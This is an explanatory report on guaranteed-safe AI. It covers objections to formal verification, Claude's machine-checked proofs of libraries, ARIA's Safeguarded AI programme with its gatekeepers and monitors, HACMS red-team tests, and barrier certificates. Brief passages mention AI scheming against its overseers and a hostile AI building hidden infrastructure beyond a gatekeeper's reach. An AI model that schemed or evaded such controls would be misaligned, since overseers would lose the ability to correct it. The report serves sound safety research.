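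A commenter on Dickson's post showed that the difficulty arises even in software. A programmer can prove that a C program never writes past the end of its memory buffers, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because a series of ordinary requests might do so and the proof checker does not contain the code of every server on the internet. Unlike the first two requirements, this one covers everything that might go wrong elsewhere as a result of what the program does.

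The best reply is to seek narrower guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues observed that developers of systems for a single task can often define safety for that task. For example, a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the molecules identified by the AI may be. Seshia's advice to write requirements for the whole system also helps. Another commenter objected that Dickson had criticised an exaggerated version of the proposals, and that the actual proposals included narrower checks, such as proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could do this by comparing each order with a list, without simulating a human body, but a new virus not on the list would pass.

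Omohundro also narrowed his aim during the exchange. When a commenter asked whether he meant to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was concentrating on infrastructure. He wanted proofs that software has no security holes and that hardware does not leak cryptographic keys, even when a powerful AI attacks them. The commenter welcomed this as a supplement to other safety work, but noted that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that the problem was "potentially huge". His intended end state would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, which would take worldwide political agreement as well as mathematics.

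Narrow specifications therefore work where people can list the dangers in advance, but the objection still applies to a general assistant. Even the lock's specification needed some negotiation. Commenters asked whether using a purpose-built device would count as picking the lock, and the two bettors appointed an arbiter to settle disputes.

### Nobody understands learned components well enough

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in conventional safety engineering, explain that engineers who assure a flight-control system need a nearly complete understanding of how its critical parts behave. They consider such an understanding infeasible for neural networks, whose inner workings are opaque. DARPA supported their work through ANSR, a separate program from Assured Autonomy.

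Understanding a system reduces the amount of testing it needs. A modern type of airliner makes 100 million to a billion flights in its service life, and regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that they expect none in that time, which means about one failure per billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, they can give it roughly even odds of running for another n. Supporting the target by testing alone would therefore take a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, and more than a century even with a thousand copies running at once.

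If engineers understand a design well enough to be 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, then according to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without a failure justify confidence in about 10n more. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so confidence for 100,000 hours might be enough, and this takes 10,000 hours of testing without a failure. The first year's flights then provide evidence for the second year. This reasoning may not apply to a neural network, because nobody has that initial understanding of its design.

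Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore place little trust in the network and surround it with simpler guards, much as the program's run-time assurance did. They acknowledge that a guard may itself need machine learning, for example to locate the other vehicles around a self-driving car. They propose layers of protection, in which a guard that uses some machine learning has a simpler guard of its own, and the last one is a conventional system that engineers can fully assure. They also recommend diversity, so that the system does not depend on a single way of perceiving its surroundings.

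Dalrymple and colleagues calculate the benefit of using diverse components. If two components each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. But two networks trained on similar images may miss the same pedestrian in poor light, in which case the second adds little. TaxiNet's failures all came from the network's estimates, so a guard with an independent measurement of position might have caught them, but one that used the same camera and a similar network would probably have made the same errors.

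Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a verifier can check what the network produces. Omohundro wrote in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* that an AI that cannot prove its program or control policy safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter thought that anyone who followed this rule in every dangerous application could not compete. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

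The two sides are closer on whether to verify large networks directly. Hatfield-Dodds calls even a small language model, with a few billion weights, intractable for verification tools. Omohundro accepted that trying to bound the behaviour of such networks may not be fruitful. To show how bounds can become useless, he gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Better methods track that both terms are the same x, but tracking every such relationship in a large network would take exponential time.

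Researchers have begun to apply this kind of safety engineering to the most capable AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a hypothetical robot manufacturer that builds another company's AI into its products. It examines whether the manufacturer could rely on Google DeepMind's safety argument about scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people who oversee it. Where that argument left concerns, the manufacturer could add protections to its own system, again placing safeguards around a component it does not fully understand.

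Bloomfield and Rushby's objection counts against relying on proofs about the network itself but not against verification in general, since engineers can verify a system like their last guard. The approach suits machines with a simple safe state and an independent way of sensing danger. A guard for a general assistant might have to recognise fraud or manipulation, which could take nearly as much intelligence as the assistant has.

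### Proofs cost too much

Until recently, only a few projects had the resources for formal verification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work of verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about 3 person-years. Dickson argued that proofs about physical machines would be so valuable that, if they were remotely practical, examples would already exist. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* estimated that rebuilding the world's infrastructure with proofs would take at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project", even with help from powerful AI.

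Omohundro, by contrast, reported in August 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and they were right. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

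The clearest evidence about software came in October 2026 from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. In a project with the verification company Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, a form of falsification that runs programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the programs meet them for every input up to a set size.

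EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could establish this. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

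According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. But they mostly establish less. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, whereas a library that always returned the wrong answer could still pass a test for crashes. At least one of the project's results was stronger. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard.

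A smaller project, Theorem's *lf-lean*, gives a better idea of the labour saved. AI models translated 1,276 statements from a verification textbook into another proof language and proved the translations correct. The models handled 97% of the statements without help. People spent about two days on six very hard ones, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimated that the whole job would otherwise have taken three person-months, or roughly 30 times as much human work.

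The objection about cost is therefore much weaker for ordinary software. The remaining technical restrictions are also easing. Claude's proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, which is much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on x86.

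Both projects verify compiled code, the form of a program that a computer runs. This helps with another of Dickson's worries, that a buyer cannot tell whether a proof describes the product they have. Anyone with the compiled file can check that it is the one the proof describes. They still have to trust the hardware, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet never sees the file.

Errors can also come from what a proof assumes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proof. The proof did not cover the runtime. Omohundro himself cited Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not rule this out. Omohundro's solution was to include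 the chip's physics in the model, but engineers can model only the effects they know about.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work goes into deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Dickson had expected this in 2024, when he wrote that AI would probably help with proving theorems but that many of the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification. For the 123 libraries, existing fuzz tests supplied the specification, and the environment to be modelled was a processor and an operating system that people had designed. The proofs concern conventional programs and do not establish anything about the behaviour of Claude, the neural network that wrote the proofs.

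## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a research funder created by an Act of Parliament and sponsored by the UK's science department (ARIA, 2025). In 2024 it started Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million, under David "davidad" Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme began with larger ambitions, but it too was turning to conventional software while Claude was writing proofs about open-source libraries.

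### The original plan

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) made the same case against relying on tests as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He wanted a guarantee covering infinitely many possible starting conditions. A "gatekeeper" would provide it by working out the consequences of an AI agent's actions and letting the agent operate only within agreed limits.

Balancing the supply and demand of electricity on a power grid was one of his examples. Applied to that task, the plan has five steps:

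1. Engineers and frontier AI (the most capable models available) write a mathematical model of the grid, including its power stations, storage and possible demand. People have to audit this model, so it must be readable.
2. They specify what counts as safe. Dalrymple suggested an upper limit on the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
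3. Developers adapt a frontier model into a neural network that can run the grid and is easy to verify. They also train a backup controller, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller, acting in the modelled grid, stays within the limit. A formally verified program checks the proof.
5. People decide whether to deploy the controller. In operation, software compares incoming data with the model, and the backup takes over when the main controller fails verification.

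Dalrymple restricted the early applications to systems that scientists already understood and whose behaviour did not depend too heavily on their exact starting state. This excludes Dickson's example of an unfamiliar virus in a human body, so much of the sceptics' argument does not apply to the grid, though it is relevant to what Dalrymple hoped would follow.

A working grid controller was meant to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Dalrymple modelled their choice as a game. On his assumptions, cooperation becomes rational if gatekeepers can make the world safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He estimated that the prevailing view was 30 years and 3%, and thought a successful programme would change it to 13 years and 6%. He did not base these figures on measurements,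 and the result he hoped for only just passes both thresholds.

The plan looks much like Assured Autonomy, with a learned controller, a monitor and a backup. But the thesis does not mention the program, and its 63 references include neither the TaxiNet study nor the racing-car study. It does cite *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which cites both. Dalrymple's citation for monitoring and backups is a 2022 paper by Mehmood and colleagues on a version of the Simplex architecture. Simplex is older than DARPA's program, so the citation does not show that he took the idea from the program.

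### ARIA changes course

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. It planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine learning. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* lists four objectives for that organisation: AI that helps write world models, AI that reasons efficiently from them, AI that verifies plans against a safety specification, and a method for training controllers with guarantees over a limited period. ARIA announced a bid deadline of 1 October 2025.

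ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund would "come online soon by default", and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the bids anyway. The agency moved the money into tools that any frontier model could use.

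Claude's work on 123 libraries showed within a year that he was right about proofs. That work does not meet the fourth objective, however. Proving things about existing code does not train a neural network to run a power grid within a certified level of risk, and ARIA's decision left no dedicated team working on that.

ARIA next changed the applications strand, for which it had planned to spend £5.4 million on ten teams and then £8.4 million on a second phase (ARIA, 2024). According to the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled the second phase for cyber-physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. The hypothesis mattered because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI that people choose to put behind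 it, and by then ARIA considered it false.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient. AI agents can write software far faster than people can check it, so ARIA is paying for open-source tools that let large numbers of agents produce verified code, hardware designs, control systems and scientific models.

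The tools include a common mathematical language for describing many kinds of system. Agents would work in a shared store that can require a valid proof before accepting a change. People would no longer read most of what the agents produce, so other tools would help them examine the specifications and assumptions, where mistakes could still do damage. Cybersecurity is the first application. Control of physical systems, in fields such as energy, transport and medical devices, is meant to follow as the tools mature, though the programme is due to end in late 2027.

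The original plan used the gatekeeper to limit what a powerful AI could do, whereas in the new one people mostly verify what AI makes and use some of it to defend against attackers who also have AI. A proof checker can reject a bad proof from an untrustworthy model, but it does not otherwise restrain the model. Ammann acknowledges that the approach still depends partly on alignment, because how much help people can safely take from AI agents depends on how reliable the agents are.

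### Cybersecurity and the HACMS precedent

In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, ARIA put £20 million into cybersecurity. ARIA argues that attackers now have the advantage because defenders must secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one. But an attack over a network works by driving software into a state its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify all the permitted behaviour and prove that the software keeps to it, there is no such state for an attacker to find.

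ARIA limited this argument to what it calls "pure cyber", which leaves out deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It also accepted much of what the sceptics say about proofs, including that the specification may be incomplete and that the assumptions may fail in use. It therefore planned to pay three to six "blue teams" to build verified software and an independent "red team" to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

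Both the call and Ammann's thesis cite DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program as evidence that this can work. The program ran from 2012 to 2017, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) says that researchers developed their methods on vehicles whose software was open to everyone in the program, and specialists then transferred the methods to restricted vehicles. The aircraft team used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

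A red team of professional hackers first had six weeks' access to the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. While the quadcopter was in flight, the hackers connected to it, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. The researchers then had three 18-month phases to make the vehicles more secure.

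In the first phase, the aircraft team rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, partly in a new language that rules out memory errors, which many attacks exploit. They proved that the aircraft had no such errors, would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The red team again had six weeks and the source code, but this time it could not get in.

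Since few manufacturers can replace all their software, the second phase mixed verified and unverified code. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, split one of the quadcopter's computers into two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for Linux with an unverified camera application. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way. The researchers then gave the red team full control of the Linux partition. While the quadcopter was flying, the team destroyed the camera application but could not affect anything needed for flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

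For the third phase, the team added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the helicopter inside a set area. Neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera infected before delivery could make the helicopter leave that area.

These are strong results, because the attackers knew the design and in the later tests started from inside the system. However, the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not physically reach the vehicle during the main tests. Fisher and colleagues also warned about assumptions in general. When other researchers tested C compilers with random programs, they found bugs even in CompCert, a verified compiler. The bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. Such proofs were also laborious, with the one for seL4 taking about 20 person-years.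 ARIA is betting that AI has removed most of that labour.

### Fisher's role, and what HACMS left unsolved

Kathleen Fisher, the paper's lead author, has been ARIA's chief executive since February 2026. DARPA's *Dr Kathleen Fisher* credits her with conceiving, creating and running HACMS as a program manager between 2011 and 2014. She left before the program ended. According to SXSW London's speaker profile, *Kathleen Fisher*, HACMS won a DARPA award in 2023 as the most influential program of the decade.

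It is uncertain whether Fisher prompted the turn to cybersecurity. Dalrymple was already citing HACMS in November 2025, after ARIA had appointed Fisher but before she arrived, and her predecessor, Ilan Gur, approved the decision to stop the machine-learning award. Fisher returned to DARPA in October 2021, while Assured Autonomy was still running, but ARIA's accounts of her career mention only HACMS.

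HACMS dealt with software that people had written and whose required behaviour they could state exactly, while Assured Autonomy took on components that had learned their behaviour. The HACMS quadcopter could still fly if its camera application failed completely, but a plane using TaxiNet relied on a camera and neural network to work out its position on the runway. A verified kernel could have stopped an attacker from tampering with that network, but it would not have corrected the network's own mistakes. HACMS is therefore good evidence that the secure software ARIA now wants first can be built, but weak evidence that a neural network can safely control a power grid.

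The two DARPA programs shared people and ideas. Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, and the University of Minnesota built a HACMS tool called Resolute, which constructs assurance cases from a model of a system's design. Both organisations later worked on assurance cases for Assured Autonomy. Cofer, the Collins engineer who explained why aviation's software checks fail for neural networks, co-wrote the paper on Resolute. Boeing supplied aircraft to both programs. The geofence is also a form of run-time assurance, so where ARIA's plans resemble Assured Autonomy, the shared ideas may come from HACMS or earlier work.

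### Controllers, backups and learned certificates

That resemblance is clearest in the physical applications Ammann leaves for later. She describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, which engineers would certify as a single system. Assured Autonomy's run-time assurance has the same arrangement, and certifying the parts together addresses a weakness in it. A backup may be safe when it starts from normal conditions but still fail if the monitor switches to it too late. A proof about the whole system has to show that the backup can recover from every state in which it might take over.

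Ammann also expects neural certificates to make learned controllers easier to verify. A certificate here is a function that gives each state of the system a number and meets conditions that together imply safety. For one common type, the barrier certificate B, the conditions can take this form:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that can come next.

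Suppose a controller halves the error in a grid's frequency every second, while changes in demand shift the frequency by up to 0.1 Hz in either direction. Let B(x) = |x| − 0.2, where x is the error in Hz, so that B(x) ≤ 0 when the error is at most 0.2 Hz. If the error is within that limit now, a second later it is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 Hz. A grid that starts within 0.2 Hz of the correct frequency therefore stays there for as long as the controller runs. Checking one step is enough, whereas the racing-car proof had to follow every possible path of the car and covered only seven seconds.

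When a system behaves randomly, a certificate can bound the probability of failure. A supermartingale certificate is a function V of the system's state that is never negative and whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If V is 0.01 at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. The guaranteed safe AI framework places verifiers that produce sound bounds of this kind at level 9 of 10.

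Nobody can write such a function by hand for a system as complicated as a real grid, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. They adjust the network until it meets the conditions on a sample of states, and a verifier then searches for a state where it fails. If the verifier finds one, the researchers add it to the sample and train the network again. The certificate is valid only once the verifier has proved that no such state remains.

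That last proof can still be hard. The next state depends on what the controller does, so if the controller is a neural network, the verifier has to bound its output over whole regions of states. Kouvaros and colleagues could do this quickly for a small network but mostly could not for a large one. The next state also comes from the world model, so any gaps in that model are also gaps in the certificate, as with the racing-car proof.

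### Funded projects and results

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on theory, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that Ammann hopes can join different kinds of model. Two address problems close to those of Assured Autonomy. Alessandro Abate's SAINT project at Oxford works on formal certification of AI agents, with a grant that the university reports as £234,000. Mirco Giacobbe's project at Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates. Abate and Giacobbe had earlier co-written a paper on learned certificates that Ammann's thesis cites. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed both projects as active in September 2026, when several others had closed.

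SAGEflex is the application closest to the original example. Its Oxford engineers want to coordinate small devices at the edge of the power grid, which are too numerous for one central computer to direct. Controllers that learn by trial and error could do this, but the University of Oxford says the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting them. Another Oxford team is developing quantitative guarantees for AI that runs business processes (University of Oxford, 2025).

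Of the application projects, SAILS, which deals with pharmaceutical supply chains, has the most detailed published results. Its team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and picked out the most promising uses. This is groundwork for the first two steps of Dalrymple's plan. ARIA has let the existing application projects run to completion and may extend a few, but the cancelled second phase was their main route to a working system. ARIA's programme pages describe no gatekeeper in charge of a real grid, factory or supply chain.

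The cybersecurity work is newer still. ARIA intended the first projects to start on 1 September 2026, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a later deadline of 31 October for further blue teams. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the winners of the first call will be announced "in the coming months". The page gives no red-team results.
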